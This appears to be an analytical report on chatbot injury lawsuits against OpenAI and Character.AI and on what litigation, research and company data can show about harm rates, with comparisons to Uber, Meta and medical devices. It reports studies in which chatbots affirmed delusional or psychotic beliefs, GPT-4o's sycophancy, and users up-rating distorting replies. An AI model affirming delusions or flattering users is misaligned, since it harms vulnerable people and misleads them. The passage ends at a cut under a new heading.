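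The existing sample also ends too early, in November 2024. The first ChatGPT injury cases concern harm from April 2025 onward, so a court would have to order a new sample.

Even a perfect sample of conversations would not be enough to calculate the share of users who were harmed. A person who had 1,000 conversations in a year, each with an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of a harmful reply, would have about a 10% chance of getting at least one. Most people who got one would presumably be fine. And a delusion that builds up over three months may not be visible in any single conversation.

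A better design would draw a random sample of users, keep each person's whole history together under a code number, and ask for permission to check their medical records. This would resemble the C8 health survey more than anything in MDL 3143. OpenAI has published some estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis, but a court-supervised sample would let outsiders check the method.

### Uber's reports and trips

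The litigation over sexual assaults by Uber drivers shows that a company's own counts can be much more informative than a count of lawsuits. Passengers sued Uber in a federal multidistrict litigation and a California coordinated proceeding. In August 2025 The New York Times reported, from sealed court records, that Uber had received reports of sexual assault or sexual misconduct on 400,181 U.S. trips between 2017 and 2022. Uber had previously published a figure of 12,522 for the same years, covering only the most serious kinds of assault.

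There were about 6.3 billion trips in that period, so the rates are:

all reports: 400,181 ÷ 6.3 billion ≈ 1 in 15,700 trips

most serious categories: 12,522 ÷ 6.3 billion ≈ 1 in 503,000 trips

Uber said that about three-quarters of the 400,181 reports concerned less serious behavior, such as flirting or comments about someone's appearance. It also said that it had not audited the reports and that some could be false. But many people who are assaulted never tell the company. The rates of reports may therefore be well above or below the rates of actual incidents, though they are still much better evidence of how often assaults happen than the roughly 3,000 lawsuits.

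Uber had already published trip totals in its safety reports, so the important new number was the larger count of incidents. The company's records also linked risk to circumstances such as late-night trips and pickups near bars. Knowing these patterns is useful for prevention in a way that a single verdict is not.

The first verdicts were mixed. In September 2025 a San Francisco jury found Uber negligent but decided that its negligence was not a substantial factor in the plaintiff's assault, so she won nothing. In February 2026 a federal jury in Phoenix awarded Jaylynn Dean $8.5 million. Her lawyers said Uber's software had rated her ride as higher risk before the driver picked her up, and nobody warned her. The jury rejected her claims of negligence and defective design, but held Uber responsible for the driver as its apparent agent.

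### Meta's research and Meta's reading of it

A filing in the social media MDL, made public in November 2025, described Project Mercury, a study Meta ran with the research company Nielsen in 2020. According to Reuters, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project. The plaintiffs say Meta buried evidence of harm, and quote an employee who told colleagues that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

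Meta says it stopped Project Mercury because the method was flawed, and that the study showed only that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they quit. The objection is fair because participants knew whether they had quit Facebook, and expecting to feel better can change how people answer a questionnaire. But it applies to almost every experiment of this kind, including the much larger one by Allcott and colleagues, which found a small improvement in adults. Project Mercury therefore adds little to what scientists knew about the size of the effect, and is more useful as evidence of what Meta's employees believed at the time.

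Another dispute is over whether to measure harmful content as a share of views or of users. The states suing Meta noted that the company's public reports for 2021 put suicide and self-harm content that broke its rules at no more than 0.05% of views. In an internal survey that year, 6.7% of Instagram users said they had seen self-harm content in the past week. The states called the public figure misleading. Meta replied that the survey measured what users perceived, while its reports counted content that violated its rules.

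Both figures could be right. A user who saw 140 posts in a week, each with a 0.05% chance of showing such content, would have about a 7% chance of seeing it at least once. A parent would probably want to know the share of users who see such content in a week, but Meta chose to publish the much smaller share of views that contain it.

Plaintiffs' lawyers choose which documents to quote out of millions of pages, so the documents that reach the public are a biased sample. The lawyers are unlikely to quote a reassuring study. Meta can quote its own favorable research, but outsiders cannot check how many studies either side left out.

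### How much stays secret

Most of what companies hand over in discovery never becomes public. Early in a case, the judge usually signs a protective order that lets each side mark documents as confidential. If a lawyer later files one of those documents with the court, the judge can seal it. This secrecy protects any trade secrets in the documents, and any medical details about people outside the case. Companies would also resist every request much harder without it.

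In 2019, Reuters examined 115 of the largest federal product liability multidistrict litigations from the previous two decades. Judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health and safety in about half of them, and in 85% of those cases they gave no explanation. The study depended on what reporters could infer from public dockets, so the true share may be higher.

Confidential settlements are even harder to count. Researchers at the Federal Judicial Center reported in 2004 that 1,270 of about 289,000 federal civil cases, or 0.44%, had a sealed settlement agreement. That figure covers only agreements filed with the court, but most settlements, including Character.AI's with Megan Garcia, are private contracts.

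Important evidence in MDL 3143 is also hidden from the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the key deposition was largely redacted in public court documents. In the publishers' sanctions brief, the results of OpenAI's internal tests and the share of conversations that OpenAI deleted are redacted. Without knowing that share, nobody outside the case can judge how much the missing conversations might distort an estimate.

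### Whether companies measure less

A company that studies the harm its product causes may be producing evidence for plaintiffs. If a test finds a problem, plaintiffs can use the result to show that the company knew, which can support punitive damages. If the company never runs the test, plaintiffs have to prove causation without that evidence. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner made this argument in 1997 in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*.

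Companies still have reasons to test their products. Courts generally expect manufacturers to do so and to know what an expert in the field would know, so ignorance is not a complete defense. Engineers also need measurements to fix problems, and good test results can help a company win in court.

Some companies have changed how they do research or write about it because of legal risk. In 2006 federal judge Gladys Kessler found that Philip Morris had used a laboratory it owned in Germany for sensitive research on smoking, which helped keep the results away from American courts. In 2014 regulators published a training presentation in which General Motors told employees to avoid words such as "defect" in their reports. Employees could still record the facts, but vague wording makes a pattern of failures harder to find.

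In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of Washington, D.C., ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect certain communications in which Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings about harm to teenagers, apparently to limit the company's liability. Meta called this routine legal advice and said that nobody had deleted any research. Williams ruled only on the city's access to the documents and did not decide whether Meta had broken the law.

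In September 2021, just after the press published leaked research on Instagram and teenagers, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested in an email that the company reconsider how it studied social issues. He observed that Apple did not seem to do such research and attracted less criticism. The email, made public in New Mexico's case against Meta, is good evidence that he saw a drawback to measuring harm, but it doesn't prove that Meta then measured less. The immediate pressure also came from a leak and bad publicity rather than from a lawsuit.

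Other claims are still allegations. Former employees told Congress in 2025 that Meta's lawyers had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in that part of its business since 2022. The motive for ending Project Mercury is also in dispute.

In MDL 3143, by contrast, the publishers allege that OpenAI already had tools to measure copying when the Times sued and kept running tests afterward, but hid what it could do. Uber likewise kept counting incidents while publishing only the most serious categories. Discovery can give outsiders at least some of the measurements that companies keep private.

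Legal discovery can reveal much less about a study that nobody ran. To find out whether lawsuits affect how much companies test, researchers would need to compare testing before and after the lawsuits began, but a decision not to test may leave no record.

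## Harm rates measured outside the courts

Researchers and companies have also studied chatbot users who never sued. Some of their figures cover distressed users, who show signs of a crisis, such as delusions or plans for suicide, whatever the reason. Others cover harmful replies, which could make things worse, for example by agreeing that spies have bugged the user's apartment. A third group covers injuries caused by the chatbot, meaning illnesses or deaths that would not have happened without it, and only these injuries belong in a harm rate.

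Counts of distressed users or harmful replies are not counts of injuries, though news reports and even official documents often treat them that way. A suicidal man who tells ChatGPT his plans and takes its advice to call a crisis line is a distressed user, but the chatbot has not harmed him and may have saved his life. A woman who laughs at a harmful reply is also uninjured.

### Experiments and surveys of ordinary users

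Experiments give the best evidence about causes. The newest, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. The two-week group became about 0.1 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group, an effect close in size to the gain in happiness that Allcott and colleagues measured when people quit Facebook. The two-week group also saw more people in person. The longer break had no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological well-being.

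Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers. Zhao and colleagues also recruited only people who would quit for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users. The trial was far too small to study psychosis. In 2019 Jongsma and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Public Health* that about 27 people per 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, researchers would need more than 150 trials of this size and length to expect one new case.

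Character.AI's users are closer to the people in the lawsuits. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 of them and reached 439 again about a year later. People who kept using chatbots intensively, or kept confiding in them, reported somewhat lower well-being and less time with other people. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the chatbots displaced human company, but they measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so it is just as possible that people who were losing friends turned to chatbots. Heavier chatbot use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey, and anyone who had become seriously ill was probably less likely to answer.

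Other trials found no effect or a benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a 21-day experiment in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The two groups showed no overall difference in loneliness. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a trial of Flourish, an app designed to improve well-being, among university students. Loneliness fell over the semester among students with and without the app, but it fell faster among those who had it. A well-being app may have little in common with a chatbot that plays a jealous girlfriend, so it makes little sense to look for one harm rate for all chatbots.

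Weaker evidence suggests a much larger benefit. Maples and colleagues reported in *npj Mental Health Research* in 2024 that 3% of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika said it had halted their suicidal thinking. But nobody can check what would have happened to those students without Replika.

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) introduced one of the largest trials, which OpenAI ran with MIT. Nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, some by text and some by voice, with different instructions about what to discuss. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but they had chosen how much to use it, so this doesn't establish that heavier use was the cause. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that no group in the trial went without a chatbot. The trial could therefore compare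 different ways of using ChatGPT, but it couldn't compare users with non-users.

### How often chatbots give harmful replies

In March 2026 Shen and colleagues published a test of ChatGPT in *JAMA Psychiatry*. They wrote 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make and compared ChatGPT's answers to them with its answers to 79 ordinary statements. The free version was the most likely to affirm disordered thinking, according to The Washington Times (2026). Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* quotes the researchers' view that every version they tested failed at a rate that would be "unacceptable in a clinical or public health context." The test shows that the failure is easy to produce, but not how often real users encounter it, because the researchers wrote all the prompts.

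Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* that, in real conversations, chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs, including dangerous ones. Because the analysis started with delusional users, it can't show how many other people received similar replies and stayed well.

The best public attempt to measure harm rates across a broad sample of conversations is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by researchers at Anthropic. The team used Anthropic's model Claude to grade 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. In 0.076% of them, or about 1 in 1,300, the team found severe "reality distortion potential," meaning that the chatbot confirmed a delusional belief or gave the user fabricated information. In 0.048%, users showed signs of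 having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. The risk was concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those on software.

These percentages count conversations rather than people, and a distorted belief is not necessarily an illness. The count might include someone who believed an invented fact about a former boss. Sharma and colleagues think their 0.048% is probably too low, because people rarely return to tell a chatbot that it misled them. That is reasonable, but grading errors could also make the figure too high. Claude's ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time on a four-level scale, so grading a moderate case as severe would count as agreement. Because severe cases are so rare, a modest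 number of these errors could change the severe rate a lot.

Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up to potentially distorting conversations more often than to others. A company that relied on satisfaction ratings could miss the problem, or make it worse by training its models on those ratings.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that an update to GPT-5 raised the share of acceptable replies from 27% to 92% in a set of difficult mental health conversations. That comparison probably exaggerates the improvement because, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built the test around cases that its existing models were handling badly. Almost any other model would look better on a test chosen that way.

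OpenAI estimates that unsatisfactory replies about mental health fell by 65% in real traffic. Outside clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, the model involved in most of the early lawsuits, and judged that the new one gave 39% fewer undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable, so any measured rate of harmful replies will depend partly on who judges them.

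### Counting users in distress

In the same document, OpenAI estimated how many people show signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT. The last column assumes the 800 million weekly users that ChatGPT had at about that time:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

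Some people belong in more than one row. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If the shares had stayed the same, 1.5 million of them would now show possible signs of suicidal planning. But both the users and the model have changed, so the shares may have changed too.

OpenAI warns that its detection system has to accept some false alarms in order to catch most real cases. Suppose that 0.05% of users truly show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags just 0.03% of everyone else would report the following share:

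(0.05% × 0.8) + 0.03% = 0.07%

That matches OpenAI's figure, but more than 40% of the flagged users would be false alarms. Converting the weekly share into a yearly one also requires knowing whether the same people reappear each week. The yearly share is also 0.07% if they are always the same people, but about 3.6% if they are entirely different every week.

Most importantly, OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% measures distress among users, which people also have without chatbots. In a 2023 government survey, 1.4% of American adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. Given that rate, OpenAI's figure is not evidence either way on whether ChatGPT makes people suicidal.

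*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which summarizes research for governments, cites OpenAI's attachment figure to support the claim that some users have developed, or are at risk of developing, "pathological emotional dependence." OpenAI had counted a different category, people with *potentially* heightened attachment, and many of them may be fine.

### Patients whose records mention chatbots

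Psychiatric records come closer to measuring injuries, since the patients are ill and a clinician has examined them. The study *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* searched records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026 and found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Raters judged that 28 of them had "AI psychosis" and that 17 had used AI without any apparent ill effect. The other 28 had delusions about AI but no record of talking to an AI. People have long had delusions about new technology, including radio and television, so a mention of ChatGPT in a patient's notes is weak evidence that ChatGPT contributed to the illness.

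In 18 of the 28 cases of AI psychosis, the raters thought the chatbot had amplified a problem that already existed. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, a higher proportion than in the other two groups. The researchers infer that people in the early stages of psychosis are especially vulnerable, but the difference could also be due to age, since first-episode patients tend to be young and young people use chatbots more. Most of the cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The model's sycophancy could explain that timing, but so could the growth in ChatGPT's use and in press coverage of AI psychosis.

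A larger Danish study searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them, most often by worsening delusions, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Another 32 appeared to use chatbots in ways that might help them, such as learning about their condition or easing loneliness. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, thinks the 38 are "the tip of the iceberg" because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. For the same reason, dividing 38 by 54,000 does not give a harm rate. The study also can't show how often chatbots make healthy people ill, because the patients were already receiving psychiatric care.

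*You're Not Crazy*, a case report by Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had been taking a prescription stimulant and had gone without sleep, and either could have contributed. In another case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of this literature, concludes that such reports can suggest how a chatbot might worsen psychosis but can't establish that it does.

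### Deaths that would happen anyway

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users who die by suicide at the American rate of about 14 per 100,000 people a year. Even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone, the expected number of deaths is:

100 million × 14 ÷ 100,000 = 14,000 per year

ChatGPT now has more than ten times as many weekly users, spread around the world. The World Health Organization's global rate is about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 90,000 of a billion users would die by suicide each year, or about 1,700 a week, even if ChatGPT contributed to none of these deaths. By the estimate of Jongsma and colleagues, about 270,000 of the same billion people would also develop a psychotic disorder each year. Many of these people would have confided in ChatGPT beforehand, simply because they used it regularly.

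A small effect would be very hard to detect in these numbers. If the chatbot in the first example raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, it would cause 140 deaths a year. But chance alone can easily move an expected total of 14,000 by 230 in either direction, so even a perfect count of deaths might not reveal the increase. A chatbot that prevented 140 deaths a year would be just as hard to detect, and that benefit would not appear in lawsuits either.

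The calculation assumes that users have the same risks as everyone else, which is unlikely. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites RAND data showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, and psychosis most often begins around those ages. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* gives estimates of roughly 25% to 50% for people of all ages, though some of the surveys covered only people who already used chatbots. People who are lonely or cannot sleep may also turn to a chatbot because they are becoming ill. But suicide is common among older men, who use chatbots less than young people do.

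If users were just 20% more likely than average to die by suicide before they tried the chatbot, 16,800 of every 100 million would die that way each year even if the chatbot caused no deaths. An analyst who compared this with the number expected at the national rate would wrongly blame the chatbot for 2,800 of the deaths.

### Why the number of lawsuits cannot give the harm rate

Some lawsuits are about injuries that the chatbot caused. Others are about coincidental injuries, meaning that the person used a chatbot and then fell ill or died for other reasons. The family may sincerely believe that the chatbot was responsible, and may never learn otherwise. The total is:

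lawsuits = (injuries caused × their chance of leading to a suit) + (coincidental injuries × their chance of leading to a suit)

Only the number of lawsuits is public. Someone could estimate coincidental injuries from background rates, but that still leaves three unknowns in one equation. Here are three ways to get 50 lawsuits over suicides from a chatbot with 100 million users and 14,000 coincidental deaths:

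| Deaths caused | Chance that a caused death leads to a suit | Chance that a coincidental death leads to a suit | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant | 0.36% | 50 |
| 400 | 2% | 0.30% | 50 |
| 2,500 | 2% | 0% | 50 |

The 2% is close to the upper limit that Localio and colleagues found for injuries from negligent hospital care in New York. Even if that figure were right for chatbots, the number of deaths caused could be anywhere from zero to 2,500. A tiny change in how often the families of coincidental victims sue would move the estimate from the second row to the first, and nobody has measured that rate.

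Lawyers read the transcript before they take a case, so they probably favor deaths that the chatbot caused. But suppose such a death is ten times as likely as a coincidental one to lead to a lawsuit. Most of the lawsuits would still be over coincidental deaths if those were more than ten times as common. With 14,000 coincidental deaths, that would be true unless the chatbot had caused at least 1,400.

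Changes in the number of lawsuits over time are no easier to interpret. If the number doubles in a year, the chatbot may have become more dangerous or gained users, or lawyers may have advertised more. Comparing products is a little more promising, since some of these influences affect all chatbots equally. If one model drew many more suits per user than its rivals, that would be a reason to investigate it. But lawyers prefer defendants who can pay, and after the first suits blamed GPT-4o, later plaintiffs could copy those complaints.

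### How litigation inflates reports of injuries

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The FDA collects reports of suspected side effects from anyone, including doctors, patients, companies and lawyers. A report doesn't have to show that the drug caused the side effect.

The acne drug isotretinoin, which Roche sold as Accutane, is a striking example. Thousands of users sued, claiming that it had given them inflammatory bowel disease, and some won millions of dollars from juries. Stobaugh, Deepak and Ehrenpreis examined the FDA's reports of this side effect from 2003 to 2011 and published the results in the *Journal of the American Academy of Dermatology* in 2013:

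| Who reported | Reports of bowel disease | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 1,944 | 87.8% |
| Doctors | 132 | 6.0% |
| Patients and other consumers | 112 | 5.1% |
| Others | 26 | 1.2% |

Lawyers sent the FDA 1,944 of its 2,214 reports linking isotretinoin to bowel disease, but only 3.6% of the reports on all drugs in the same period. Their clients may well have had the disease, so the reports were not necessarily false, but litigation had inflated the total too much for it to be a reliable sign of risk. Most later studies found no increase in bowel disease among people who took the drug, and in 2018 New Jersey's highest court upheld the exclusion of the plaintiffs' experts.

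Vaccine reports have the same weakness. Goodman and Nordin (*Pediatrics*, 2006) found that litigation accounted for most of the reports to the national vaccine database about thimerosal, a preservative that some parents blamed for autism, and for many of the reports about autism. Researchers who used the database to look for a link with autism were therefore counting some claims that lawyers had already prepared.

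Publicity does not always have such a large effect. In a 2014 *Drug Safety* study of 100 drugs, Hoffman and colleagues found little evidence that FDA warnings generally caused a large increase in reports. Lawsuits inform patients as warnings do, but they also give lawyers a reason to find and record as many cases as they can. The isotretinoin figures are therefore probably a better guide to what happens once mass litigation begins, though one drug can't show how large the effect usually is.

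Chatbots have no equivalent of the FDA's database, so people rely on lawsuits, news stories and clinical notes. Publicity affects the notes too. Aarhus University quotes Østergaard as saying that Danish records rose partly, he thinks, because staff had become more aware of the technology. He welcomes this awareness because it helps doctors find patients they would have missed, but it makes a rising count a poor measure of rising harm.

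### A study that could measure the harm

To learn how often a chatbot causes psychosis or suicide, researchers would need to know what happens to similar people who don't use it. Now that chatbots have a billion weekly users, people who avoid them altogether are becoming unusual in ways that may affect their health. Researchers can pay a randomly chosen group to stay off chatbots for two weeks, but few people would stay off them for years.

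Comparing two versions of the same product would be easier. Companies often release changes to some users before others. OpenAI could choose the first group at random when it introduces, say, a limit on what ChatGPT remembers from emotional conversations. Independent researchers would ask both groups for permission to link their accounts to hospital and death records, then count psychiatric admissions and deaths over the next year. They would publish their plan in advance, and the company would have no control over the results. Denmark would be a good place to start, because its national health records use a single identification number for each resident.

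The groups would have to be enormous. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual level of statistical significance, with yearly rates r₁ and r₂:

people per group ≈ 7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

If one version led to 3 psychiatric admissions per 10,000 users and the other to 2, detecting the difference would take about 392,000 people in each group. Detecting a 10% difference in suicides, from a baseline of 14 per 100,000, would take nearly 12 million in each. That is about twice Denmark's population, so a study of suicide would have to cover several countries or count suicide attempts, which are much more common. Only a company with hundreds of millions of users could run such a study.

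A random release can't measure the total harm rate, because everyone in it uses a chatbot. But it would show whether a safer design was feasible and would have prevented injuries, which matters in court. A company that is already confident that a change saves lives should give it to everyone immediately, so random release is ethical only when the benefit is in doubt or the company can't reach everyone at once.

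Chat logs could help researchers estimate the total harm. They could compare the chatbot use of patients admitted with psychosis in the weeks before admission with the same patients' use several months earlier. Because each patient is compared only with themselves, differences between patients in age, genes or family history don't affect the result. Early psychosis could still be the cause of heavy use, since a person in that stage may stop sleeping and start chatting all night. The content of the logs might show whether the strange beliefs came before or after the heavy use.

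UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that would compare patients' chat logs with their mental health history and treatment records. The study could reveal a good deal about how chatbots affect people who are already ill, but to estimate a harm rate, the researchers would also need logs from people who stayed well, chosen at random from the same group of users.

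### What one transcript can prove

Despite these problems, a single lawsuit can still prove that a safeguard failed. If a transcript shows that ChatGPT told a user his neighbors were poisoning him, then ChatGPT can produce that reply. An engineer can look for the cause without knowing how many people it happens to each year.

Transcripts from lawsuits are especially useful for studying failures that develop slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that users drift into delusions or suicidal crises over days or weeks, so safety tests should follow whole conversations instead of grading single replies. The 79 statements in the *JAMA Psychiatry* study could not reveal a problem that appears only after a month, but a plaintiff's complete history can show when the chatbot began to agree with a false belief and whether its memory carried the belief into the next conversation.

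On the day Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Two months later, it reported a new test built from long, difficult conversations and estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in them. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit led to the test. A long transcript can expose the weakness OpenAI acknowledged, which a short test would miss.

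A transcript is less useful for choosing a remedy. Suppose a company could prevent a failure by ending every conversation in which a user mentions suicide. Whether that would save lives depends on how many people the chatbot helps in such conversations and how many it harms, and a transcript of one failure can't show either number.

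## What lawsuits and settlements do to safety practice

Companies facing lawsuits often change their products without knowing how many people the changes will help. In industries with a longer record of litigation than AI, economists have found good evidence that the threat of lawsuits changes what companies and doctors do, but much weaker evidence that it reduces injuries.

### Measured effects in other industries

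*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. It estimated that liability costs raised the average firm's ratio of research spending to sales by 15%. The effect was positive at low and moderate costs but negative at very high ones. However, the study compared different firms rather than the same firms over time, so the link may exist because makers of complicated products face more lawsuits and also need more research.

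The jaw implant cases are stronger evidence that liability can hold back innovation. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of these implants, went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Suppliers of polymers and silicone then began to withdraw from the whole implant market. Galasso and Luo's *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019) compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. They recovered only after Congress protected suppliers of raw materials in 1998.

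Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but they could not subtract the injuries those devices might have caused. They also suggest the same could happen in AI. OpenAI supplies its models to many small developers, and it might cut off those that make companion chatbots if injured users could sue it after a developer went bankrupt.

The closest study to today's mass litigation, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), followed 45 medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company faced multidistrict litigation over one kind of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA to sell a new device of that kind. The drop was about half as large for rivals selling the same kind of device. The litigation lasted about seven years on average, and applications recovered within about two years of its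 end. Applications for other kinds of device did not slow.

The companies filed more safety-related patents during the litigation but seem to have waited to sell the resulting products, partly because a plaintiff might use a redesign as evidence that the old product was defective. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars this use of a later safety change, though a plaintiff can still cite the change to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that. California has a similar rule, but its courts do not apply it to strict liability claims. If a California judge decides that ChatGPT is a product, plaintiffs could use OpenAI's improvements as evidence against the company in a strict liability case.

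Devices introduced during and after litigation looked safer. A smaller share of their reported problems involved injury or death, and the number of such reports also fell. But Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients had used each device, so they could not calculate an injury rate.

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) did measure accident rates, and found that they fell when liability ended. It used a 1994 law that stopped people from suing the makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. The makers could no longer change planes they had built decades earlier, so any effect had to come from owners and pilots. According to Tabarrok's 2013 blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* on Marginal Revolution, the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, apparently because owners flew somewhat less and more cautiously. This result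 is weak evidence about chatbots, because OpenAI can still change its product and a person developing psychosis is badly placed to take more care.

Research on doctors shows how much caution the fear of lawsuits can produce. Active-duty American soldiers cannot sue over treatment at a military hospital, but their families can, and so can soldiers treated at civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber compared these groups, and used the closing of some base hospitals, to separate the effect of liability from other differences between hospitals. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that inpatients who could not sue received about 5% less care and 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients did worse, though they did not consider this conclusive. The effect of liability may also differ outside the military, where patients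 are generally less healthy and fewer doctors are on salary.

### Changes at Character.AI and OpenAI

AI companies have reacted much faster than device makers, perhaps because they can change software without new approval from a regulator. Most of their best-known safety changes came soon after a lawsuit or court hearing, but each also has at least one other plausible explanation:

| Date | Change | Nearby legal event | Other possible causes |
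|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI limits sexual chats with minors | Megan Garcia sues the same day | Press coverage of her son's death |
| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls | The Raines sue on August 26 | Federal inquiry, two attorneys general |
| November 25, 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for minors | Several families' suits are pending | Federal inquiry, new state law, Senate bill |
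| January 20, 2026 | OpenAI begins wide use of age prediction | Seven more suits in November | New state law, plans for adult content |
| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Hearing on grouping the cases on January 30 | Few remaining users |
| May 7, 2026 | OpenAI adds Trusted Contact | More suits join the California group | Advice from clinicians |
| August 18, 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Florida sues in June | New school year |

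eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the 2024 limits appeared on the day Garcia sued. Character.AI could hardly have designed them in a day, so the work had probably begun earlier, although the company may have known that a lawsuit was coming.

A year later, Character.AI said in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) that it was ending open-ended chats for minors because of news reports, questions from regulators, and advice from safety experts and parents. Futurism pointed out that the announcement never mentioned the lawsuits. This omission proves little, because a company being sued has good reason not to link a safety change to the allegations. Regulators were also putting real pressure on the company. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, notes that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating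 seven chatbot companies. The day before the announcement, two senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors.

OpenAI linked its plans more directly to people who had been harmed. On the day the Raines sued, it said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to describe its safety work sooner than planned. This is good evidence that the cases affected when OpenAI described its work, but not that they changed the designs. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI said it aimed to help families guide teenagers' use of ChatGPT, and it credited advice from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both were then reviewing its restructuring plan, so OpenAI had a strong reason to listen to them even without a lawsuit.

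OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the company estimates users' ages to protect teenagers and give adults more freedom. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) adds that OpenAI was preparing to allow adult content. To do that, the company would have needed some way to identify minors even if nobody had sued.

The retirement of GPT-4o looks most like a response to litigation, because OpenAI (2026) announced it the day before a judge heard arguments on grouping lawsuits over that model. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models had the qualities people liked in it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had also withdrawn GPT-4o in August 2025 and restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. The ChatGPT injury suits cannot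 have caused that first withdrawal, which came before the Raines sued, but they may have made OpenAI less willing to reverse the second.

Trusted Contact lets an adult name a friend or relative whom OpenAI may alert if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains the feature by citing expert guidance that social connection protects against suicide. The company had already mentioned the feature in the post that discussed the grouping of the California cases, but under a separate heading. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that product was meant to help teenagers learn, with stronger protections by default.

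A company that had not been sued would make a useful comparison. Meta comes close, since it announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025 after Reuters reported that Meta's guidelines had allowed "romantic or sensual" chats with children. Bad publicity may therefore be enough to prompt such changes, although the comparison is rough because Meta was already facing thousands of suits over social media. Discovery could provide better evidence by showing when engineers started work on each change and what their managers wrote about it.

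I think the Raine case probably sped up OpenAI's work, given the company's own statement, but the public record does not show by how much.

### How a standard of care forms

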